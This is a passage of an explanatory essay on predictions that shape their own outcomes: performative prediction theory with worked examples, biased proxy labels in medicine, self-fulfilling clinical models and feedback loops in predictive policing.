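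A failed test is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small, and a pass proves little more. Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, and could not establish that it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted either being under 25 or being Black. The result for race had a p-value of 0.0255, just above the required 0.025. Even if COMPAS had passed, it could still have been a poor guide to reoffending, because the test relies on re-arrest being an acceptable stand-in for reoffending.

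Beyond this point a principal has to rely on assumptions. Some methods try to reconstruct the true outcome. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), for example, uses other measurements that the source of the bias does not affect, but someone has to judge which measurements those are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating the true outcome under every plausible assumption, as they did for offending, and checking whether the choice of features changes. If it does, a court that still wants a score has to decide what it believes about unrecorded crimes. It can at least describe the score accurately, as a forecast of re-arrest.

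## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Forecasts are harder to check when people act on them and change the outcome. A hospital's risk score doesn't change how many chronic illnesses a patient already has, so researchers can compare the two. But a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that forecasts light traffic on a road may send enough drivers there to jam it. The builder then needs to know which forecast would be accurate after people respond to it, and the principal needs to know whether it wants that response.

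### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Robert Merton (1948) imagined a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. His main concern was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with few other jobs, so they did break strikes, and the unionists took this as proof. Merton cited as evidence that exclusion came first the virtual disappearance of Black strikebreaking in industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers. A forecast can also make itself false, as the traffic forecast does, and Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy".

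*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds a condition to Merton's definition, which is that some of the people involved must mistake an outcome they caused for evidence that the belief was true all along. The mistake is easy to make because a teacher whose attention made a pupil excel sees the same exam results as a teacher who recognised real talent. To tell the two apart, someone has to change the belief and see whether the outcome changes. Experimenters have done this by telling teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, had unusual potential, then comparing those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. A deployed model raises the same difficulty, since a run of correct forecasts does not show whether the outcomes would have happened without the model.

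The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast an economy correctly in public, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper the same year, replied that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the argument. The forecast p and the outcome are both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and R(p) is the outcome that follows if p is published. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so if R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where the outcome equals the forecast.

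A traffic model in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a forecast that stays accurate after people respond to it. Suppose a journey in the rain takes 40 minutes if drivers expect the usual 30, and each extra minute in the forecast shortens the journey by a quarter of a minute by keeping some drivers off the road. If an app forecasts p minutes, the journey takes R(p) = 40 − 0.25(p − 30) minutes. A forecast of 40 will be wrong, because the journey will take 37.5 minutes, but a forecast of 38 will be right.

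The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know R, which depends on how far the public believes the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Continuity can also fail. For example, if a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast is below a cut-off, a tiny change in the forecast can greatly change a pupil's prospects.

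A correct forecast may also be one that nobody wants. In Merton's parable, a forecast that the bank would fail could have come true, and so could a forecast that it would survive.

### From a single forecast to a trained model

Machine learning mostly ignored this debate until 2020, when a group at Berkeley proposed a framework for models whose predictions affect their own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions performative. The framework centers on the distribution map D(θ), where θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) gives the distribution of features and labels that will appear after someone deploys the model θ. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

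Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of the model θ on data from the distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The framework then has two notions of a good model. A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θₛ produces:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ.

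A model θₒ is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

A firm that retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back, so it never finds a reason in the data to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. An optimal model has a loss at least as low as a stable one, but it is harder to recognise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that data from one deployment are enough to check whether a model is stable. To check whether it is optimal, the firm would have to know what data every other possible model would produce.

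The basic framework leaves out effects that build up over time. It assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, no matter how many years the firm has used it.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model forecasts a probability of 1/2 + tx, and the event then happens with probability

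1/2 + mx + etx.

Here m is the effect of the feature itself, e is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, and t is the parameter that training adjusts.

The coin example with m = 0.1 also describes the biased firm that promotes 60% of group A and 40% of the equally skilled group B. Let x be 1 for A and −1 for B. Suppose managers give better assignments to people with higher scores, and raising a person's forecast by 10 percentage points therefore raises their chance of promotion by 2.5 points, so e = 0.25.

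A stable model's forecasts must match the promotion rates that result from them, so t = m + et, which gives

t = m/(1 − e) = 0.133.

To find the optimal model, write p for the true probability and q for the forecast. The expected squared loss is still p(1 − p) + (q − p)², but p now depends on t:

PR(t) = 1/4 − (m + et)² + (t − m − et)² = 1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t².

If e is below 1/2, this is lowest at

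t = m/(1 − 2e) = 0.2.

| Model | t | Forecast for A / B | Promotion rate for A / B | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.600 / 0.400 | 0.2500 |
| Trained on the original records | 0.100 | 0.600 / 0.400 | 0.625 / 0.375 | 0.2350 |
| Performatively stable | 0.133 | 0.633 / 0.367 | 0.633 / 0.367 | 0.2322 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.200 | 0.700 / 0.300 | 0.650 / 0.350 | 0.2300 |

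The optimal model forecasts 0.70 for group A when the true rate is 0.65. This error adds 0.0025 to the loss, but the exaggerated forecasts also push promotion rates further from one half, where outcomes are hardest to predict. That lowers the p(1 − p) part of the loss from 0.2322 to 0.2275, which is more than the error adds. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 30, although nobody's skill has changed. A firm that considered the original gap unjust would find each model in the table worse than the one before.

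If the feedback were negative, with e = −0.25, the optimal model would understate the difference between the groups. It would forecast 0.57 for group A when the true rate was 0.58, because a more extreme forecast would push the rates closer to one half.

The example also shows that proper scores such as squared loss and log loss are guaranteed to reward an honest forecast only if the forecast doesn't change the probability of the outcome. Both losses give the same stable model here, but the optimal t is 0.20 under squared loss and about 0.19 under log loss. The size of the exaggeration therefore depends on the choice of loss, which the principal may never have considered.

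Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering performative risk. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning lowers the first term by fitting the existing data, and steering lowers the bracketed term by moving people towards data that the model fits better. Suppose the firm is using the stable model and considers replacing it with the optimal one. On current data, the optimal model has a higher loss than the stable one, 0.2367 against 0.2322. After deployment, its loss falls to 0.2300, and the whole drop of 0.0067 comes from steering.

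Steering the outcome does not always make a forecast more accurate. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' traffic model, the stable and optimal forecasts are the same because weather and the forecast fully determine the journey time. A correct forecast therefore already has zero loss, and there is no uncertainty left to reduce.

### When retraining settles down, and where

Organisations usually deal with shifting data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version, repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model is the best predictor of the data that the previous one produced. For the firm, the next t is 0.1 + 0.25t. If the scores start equal, t goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, and approaches the stable value of 0.133.

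Retraining is certain to settle in this way if three quantities satisfy a condition:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counted as probability times the distance it travels.
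- The smoothness constant β limits how strongly the data affect training. If a case changes by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.
- The strong convexity constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. It must curve at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a given shift in the data moves its minimum, and the condition ensures that a change in the model moves the minimum by less than the model itself changed. In the coin example, only the labels change and γ and β are both 2, so the factor is e and each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

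Outside these conditions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Successive retrained models then alternate between forecasting 1 and 0 forever. They also show that if the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can switch endlessly no matter how weak the feedback is. Replacing full retraining with many small updates does not help in general, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that γ/β is also the exact limit for gradient descent.

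Even when retraining does settle, the result can be bad. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how quickly the loss changes with the data. This sounds reassuring, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the bound can be too wide to exclude any model. In their counterexample, the data always equal εθ and the loss on a case z is −βθz + γθ²/2, so the performative risk is

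PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

If β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ ranges from −1 to 1, the condition for convergence holds because 0.75 is less than 1. The performative risk is −0.25θ², so the best models are θ = 1 and θ = −1, and the worst is θ = 0. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. A firm that started with one of the best models would move toward the worst one, even though each new model would fit the latest data better than the previous model did. The loss is artificial and does not measure prediction error, but the example shows that a model can be bad even when retraining no longer changes it.

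Miller and colleagues recommend minimising performative risk directly. They prove that if ε is at most γ/(2β) and the distribution map meets a further condition, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The same threshold appears in the coin example, where performative risk has a minimum only when e is below 1/2. A firm can look for the minimum by trying different models, or by estimating how people respond and then optimising against that estimate. Either way, it needs evidence about how people react to models other than the current one.

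### Forecasts that agree with their own effects

Schools, courts and banks often act when a score crosses a cut-off. The convergence results do not cover this practice, because it makes the response to a prediction discontinuous. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a builder can still find a self-consistent predictor efficiently if the predictor is allowed to randomise.

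The method treats forecasting as a repeated game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Some algorithms stay calibrated over time even against such an opponent, and a population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to predict. The builder runs one of these algorithms for n rounds and keeps every prediction rule it produces. The final predictor picks one of those rules at random for each case. Its errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary supervised learning.

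The result is also stronger than the one from 1954. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani required only that the forecast match the outcome overall. Perdomo's predictor is multicalibrated, meaning its forecasts also match outcomes within each of many groups that the builder specifies in advance. If the outcome is a yes-or-no event and the builder specifies suitable checks, the predictor is also performatively stable under squared loss. But the result requires that forecasts change only outcomes, not features, so it does not cover loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a model.

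Perdomo also shows that a predictor can be self-consistent and still predict poorly. Suppose that after a forecast of p, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast matches the probability that results from it. A predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous calibration test almost perfectly, yet its squared loss is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could get. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.01.

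Those two forecasts have the same performative risk. The event happens 1% of the time after one forecast and 99% of the time after the other. If the event is a loan default, the bank and its customers would care a great deal which forecast the builder chose, but performative risk gives the builder no reason to prefer either.

### How far a predictor can steer people

A forecaster whom nobody heeds has only learning available, while a dominant platform can gain a lot from steering. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of the difference. Let z(u) be the data of person u as things stand, and let z_f(u) be the data that person would have if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new model. The firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause:

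P = sup over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist is whatever measure of change the investigator cares about, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video.

If performative power is low, a model trained on existing data is close to optimal, because steering can gain little. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly can have considerable power, since people will change their behaviour as long as they lose no more by changing than they gain from the service. The power is greatest when the firm can tailor its decisions to individuals. Competition reduces it, and even two firms can reduce it to zero if they offer perfect substitutes.

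An outsider can estimate this power without knowing what a firm's algorithm optimises. On a video site, for example, researchers can measure how much more people watch an item because it appears in the top position. Since the site could reorder its items, the effect gives a lower bound on its power.

Hardt and colleagues suggest that such a site might steer people by rewarding creators for making consistent videos, so that their audiences become easier to predict, or by recommending addictive content. The measure records how much people change, whether the change is good or bad, so a school that turned likely dropouts into graduates would also score highly.

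### Putting the principal's welfare into the objective

Stability and optimality are both defined by a model's loss, and the usual losses don't measure whether the resulting world is a good one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a setting where low loss and a good outcome are clearly different. Some American school districts forecast each pupil's chance of graduating so that they can give extra help to those with low scores and change the outcome.

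A hypothetical pupil has a 10% chance of graduating without help and a 50% chance with it. The school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 30%.

| Forecast | Help | Chance of graduating | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Never | 10% | 0.13 |
| 0.30 or just below, at random | Half the time | 30% | 0.21 |
| Just below 0.30 | Always | 50% | 0.29 |

The performatively optimal forecast is 0.30. It overstates the pupil's chances just enough that the school doesn't help, and its loss is low because a pupil who will almost certainly fail is easy to predict. The random forecast is self-consistent in Perdomo's sense, since pupils with a forecast of about 0.30 do graduate about 30% of the time, but chance decides whether a pupil gets help. Ranking the three options by loss reverses their ranking by graduation. A forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment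 can score well for a similar reason.

The forecast with the lowest loss can also be the best one for the pupil. If help would raise a pupil's chances from 50% to 90% and the school's cut-off is 0.60, the lowest loss comes from a forecast that triggers help. But this is a coincidence of the numbers, so the school cannot rely on it for every pupil.

Perdomo notes that the framework's definitions also allow a loss that doesn't measure prediction error, such as −y, which is lowest when the outcome y is highest. If y is 1 for a pupil who graduates, minimising this loss means raising the graduation rate, so the school in the example would always help. Hardt and colleagues also note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to objectives other than accuracy.

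This change of objective makes ordinary training useless. With −y as the loss, Risk(θ, D(φ)) is minus the graduation rate under the current model φ, which is the same for every candidate θ. Every model is therefore performatively stable, and retraining cannot identify a better one. Any improvement must come from steering, so the school has to find out how pupils respond to help, either by experiment or from a causal model.

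The forecasts also stop being informative. Any number below 0.30 triggers help, so a forecast of 0 would serve the school as well as a forecast of 0.29. To equalise promotions through its scores alone, the biased firm would have to set t to −0.4, forecasting 0.1 for group A and 0.9 for group B. Half of each group would then be promoted, but the squared loss would rise to 0.41. Managers who compared the scores with actual promotions would soon stop trusting them, which would weaken the feedback the plan depends on. Palacio-Vera raises this problem about the 1954 theorems, where the correct forecast depends on how much people believe it.

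*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) summarises the philosopher Khosrowi's account of a related dispute between an "appraisal" view, on which modellers may welcome a forecast's good effects, and a "mitigation" view, on which they should anticipate the effects and correct for them. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because appraisal lets values undermine a model's credibility and mitigation may give up real benefits. The firm's reversed scores are an extreme case of values undermining credibility.

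A principal can combine the two aims. The firm might minimise PR(t) plus λ times the squared gap between the groups' promotion rates, where λ states how much accuracy it would give up for equality. With the numbers above, the best choice is

t = 0.1(1 − λ)/(0.5 + 0.25λ).

When λ is 0, the model is performatively optimal. When λ is 1, it gives everyone a score of 0.5, and when λ is very large, its scores approach the reversed scores. The promotion gap is still 20 points at λ = 1, because equal scores stop the model from adding to the supervisors' bias but do not remove it.

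Steering also affects what the principal can learn afterwards. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model's performance on a sample carries over to a population when its predictions change the sample, the population or both. In the worst case, an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks more accurate on the sample than it is on the population. They find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A school that wants its forecasts to have a large effect should therefore expect weaker guarantees from its own pupils' data. Rodemann and colleagues also find that retraining on affected samples can improve those guarantees.

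Perdomo describes an earlier approach, developed with Kim, that avoids some of these difficulties by learning how outcomes respond to each possible decision. For the pupil in the example, such a model would estimate a 10% chance of graduating without help and a 50% chance with it. Both estimates can be accurate, and the school can use them to pursue whatever objective it likes. The approach covers yes-or-no outcomes and a limited set of decisions. It also needs evidence about what happens under each decision, and a school that has always helped its weakest pupils has no record of how they would have done without help.

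## Accurate forecasts that lead to worse treatment

A model's forecasts can be misleading before anyone acts on them, because past decisions helped produce the outcomes it learns from. In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Tal (2023) recounts in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that the team's neural network predicted deaths well. But a second algorithm, which extracted readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

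The rule matched the records, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Their death rate was lower because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the forecasts to choose whom to send home would have picked patients with asthma, although earlier asthma patients had survived because doctors kept them in the hospital.

### The outcome under past care

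Suppose that patients of a certain kind die with probability r₁ if they get intensive care and r₀ if they don't, and that a share s of them got it in the past. If doctors chose among these patients without regard to any further sign of risk, a model trained on the records will approach

s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀.

Suppose asthmatics have a 20% risk of death without intensive care and a 6% risk with it, and 90% of them received it. For other patients the risks are 10% and 5%, and 10% received it. The model then forecasts a 7.4% risk for asthmatics and 9.5% for everyone else. Both forecasts are correct, but asthmatics are at greater risk with or without intensive care, and intensive care lowers their risk more.

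Tal calls the problem target specification bias, a mismatch between the quantity that decision makers want and the quantity that the labels record. A doctor wants to know what would happen under the treatment being considered, but the label records what happened under the treatment the patient got. Tal distinguishes this from errors in the labels, since the hospital counted its deaths correctly. It also differs from the problem with the health-cost algorithm, which used spending as a proxy for illness, because here both the label and the target are deaths. A better label would not solve the problem, and more records from the same hospital would repeat it. The hospital also could not ethically create the missing labels by denying asthmatics intensive care.

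Tal recommends learning from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. Metrologists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and include the remaining doubt in the clock's uncertainty. Tal wants builders of medical models to report accuracy in the same way, by comparing forecasts with the outcomes patients would have under equal care. By that standard, raising the forecasts for asthmatics would make the model fairer and more accurate, although its forecasts would match the labels less well.

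One weakness of the comparison is that metrologists agree on one definition of the second, while "equal care" could mean that everyone gets intensive care or that no one does. The gap between asthmatics and other patients is 1 percentage point in the first case and 10 in the second. Tal accepts that doctors may need several such predictions, and that patients, insurers and managers may want different ones.

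### A higher score after a worse policy

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) study what happens when doctors act on such forecasts. In their main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It decides to keep treating those with the best chance of surviving six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

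In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20% without it.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Only patients with good forecasts (slow tumours) | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |
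| Only patients with poor forecasts (fast tumours) | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| No one | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that scores 0.5 ranks patients no better than guessing, and one that scores 1 ranks them perfectly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) show in an earlier version of the paper that when a model gives only two different forecasts, as here, AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher forecast and the share of non-survivors with the lower one. Under the old policy these shares are 35/55 and 30/45, which average 0.65. Under the new one they are 35/45 and 40/55, which average 0.75.

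The centre's policy therefore leads to 10 more deaths in every 100 patients while the model appears to improve. Survival is no better than if the centre had stopped radiotherapy altogether, and the patients who still get it suffer the side effects without benefit. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have halved the number of treatments without causing any more deaths.

The general result, which is van Amsterdam and colleagues' main theorem, is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. They call a model harmful if some group does worse after deployment than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises. The result concerns a single treatment and a single yes-or-no feature. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same.

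Suppose the model forecasts survival, and the treatment improves survival both for patients with poor forecasts and for those with good ones. Deployment can harm patients with poor forecasts by taking the treatment away from them, or help patients with good forecasts by giving it to them. Either change widens the survival gap between the groups and raises AUC. This is true however accurate the model was on the old records, so a successful validation study, even at another hospital, doesn't rule out the harm.

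Since only one group's treatment changes, someone who knows the old policy can work out what a change in AUC means:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

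The last row covers a new heart-attack score that leads doctors to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to high-risk patients. If the drugs work, these patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's, and the score's AUC falls. A hospital that dropped the score because its AUC fell would lose a score that was helping patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of patient risk and treatment effect. They found harmful self-fulfilling models even among treatments that help on average and work about equally well in both groups, and in some settings AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so they do not measure how often hospitals deploy such models. Hospitals also rarely treat everyone or no one, and AUC can fall simply because a model works badly on new patients. The researchers suggest using the table to look for harm after a hospital has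 deployed a model without a proper test, but advise against planning to rely on it.

Doctors do use forecasts in the way the theorem describes. They use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. Fybish and Susnjak cite research that found that self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions directly affected survival. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that rations ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. The hospital denies it to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival rate then falls, and if the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

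A forecast can hide evidence even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* uses the term "operative" for prophecies that affect only how the predicted outcome comes about. For instance, a patient who would have died anyway may die after doctors withdraw treatment because of a forecast. No one can tell from the records whether treatment would have prevented the death.

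### Models that stay calibrated

Checking calibration would have revealed a problem at the radiotherapy centre, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. If nothing else has changed, survival below the forecast means that the group is doing worse than it used to. But if the centre responded by retraining the model, the new model would forecast 20%, the centre would go on withholding radiotherapy, and the forecasts would match the outcomes. The new model would be performatively stable, in the sense used in the previous section.

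Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

This conclusion is right about the predicted outcome but too strong in general. If the centre had used the model to treat only the fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same in both groups and the model would have remained calibrated, but half of the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. The proof also assumes that each group has its own forecast. If two groups shared a forecast, better outcomes in one could offset worse outcomes in the other, and the model would look calibrated even though outcomes had changed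 in both.

### Patrols that create their own records

Radiotherapy changes whether a patient lives, whereas a police patrol may change how much crime is recorded without changing how much occurs. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary by the human rights statistics group HRDAG, describes the resulting loop. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so a model trained on the records predicts more crime there. The department then sends more patrols, which find more crime to record.

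Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a simulation to study PredPol, a commercial system that divides a city into small squares. PredPol gives each square a background crime rate and raises the rate for a while after each recorded incident, much as seismologists model aftershocks. Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. Isaac's dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), describes the simulation in more detail.

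Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, but police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, and the algorithm selected mostly the same places. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. When the researchers added a 20% chance that patrols would discover extra crimes in the targeted squares, the algorithm gave increasingly high odds that crime was concentrated there.

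The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol made for a police department. Critics also objected to the choice of drug crimes, which people may not commit where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, and that the feedback result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. But the result depends on the researchers' assumption that patrols find extra crime.

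Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. An urn holds a balls for area A and b balls for area B, one for each recorded crime. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B, another ball for that area goes into the urn. The next new ball is for area A with probability

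aλ_A/(aλ_A + bλ_B).

To learn the true crime rates, the department would need this to be λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), but the counts a and b also affect it. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the initial records, and the system never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

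"Eventually" can mean a very long time, because the formula implies that in this example b grows roughly in proportion to a to the power 1.1. Starting from equal counts, a would have to grow ten-billion-fold before the second area got ten times as many patrols as the first. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more or old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using Oakland data, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. When the area with the most recorded crime was paired with the second-highest area, it should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100%.

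Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police go. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busiest area about 60% of patrols in the long run, much closer to the correct share of 56.7%. The researchers also found a way to correct the records without changing the algorithm. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the department randomly discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. With this filter, the simulated patrols settled near the correct split.

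The filter works only if officers and residents record crime at rates that match the true crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Akpinar and colleagues on synthetic data for Bogotá that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom report crime. No patrol had influenced those records, so correcting for patrols would not have helped.

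Evidence from actual policing is more reassuring, but limited. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but also roughly twice as much crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

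The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have been biased themselves, so it does not show that the arrests were fair. The algorithm used data on burglaries and car crime, which victims usually report. The researchers warn that there may be reason for pessimism about systems that use arrests or crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, and records made on algorithm days could influence the analysts' maps.

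Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to study longer-term effects. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes. PredPol detected a larger share of crime in seven settings, and in five it had a smaller average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight. They shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of aggravated assault, and towards White ones in most settings when it used records of all crimes.

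The Baltimore study treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened, so it cannot measure bias already in the records. But it suggests that replacing the algorithm with hot-spot policing would not end the feedback, because that method also sends officers back to where they recorded crime before.

### Predicting the outcome of each possible action

As in the school example, the remedy is to make a separate prediction for each possible decision. For the radiotherapy centre, the model would give 70% with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with treatment or 20% without it for fast-growing ones. Doctors could then see that only patients with fast-growing tumours benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend either this approach, called prediction under intervention, or models that directly estimate the treatment's effect on each kind of patient.

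The centre had treated everyone, so to build such a model it would need a trial or records from places that treated similar patients differently.

Even if the records include both treated and untreated patients, the two groups may not be comparable. Suppose that intensive care cuts the risk of death from 30% to 20% for severe pneumonia and from 5% to 3% for mild pneumonia. If 80% of intensive-care patients and 10% of patients on ordinary wards have severe pneumonia, then 16.6% die in intensive care and 7.5% die on the wards. Without a record of severity, a model would estimate that intensive care more than doubles the risk of death. To use ordinary records, researchers therefore have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They cannot verify this from the records alone, although a doctor may know what is missing. Large randomised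 trials avoid the assumption, but they also need detailed information about each patient, collected before treatment.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, as a partial fix for models that learn from their own effects. A model could also learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, though these patients are unlikely to be typical, since doctors presumably had a reason to continue treatment.

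A model of outcomes under each treatment also needs a different kind of test, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors have access to the model and others do not. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients measures the effect of using the model. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed in the meantime.

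Developers and regulators mostly judge medical prediction models by their accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* reports that developers benchmark most medical early-warning systems on predictive accuracy, with no mechanism to hold them accountable for patients' outcomes. One system appeared to reduce deaths, but the evidence came from a before-and-after comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from American and European medical regulators also focuses on predictive performance when monitoring deployed models.

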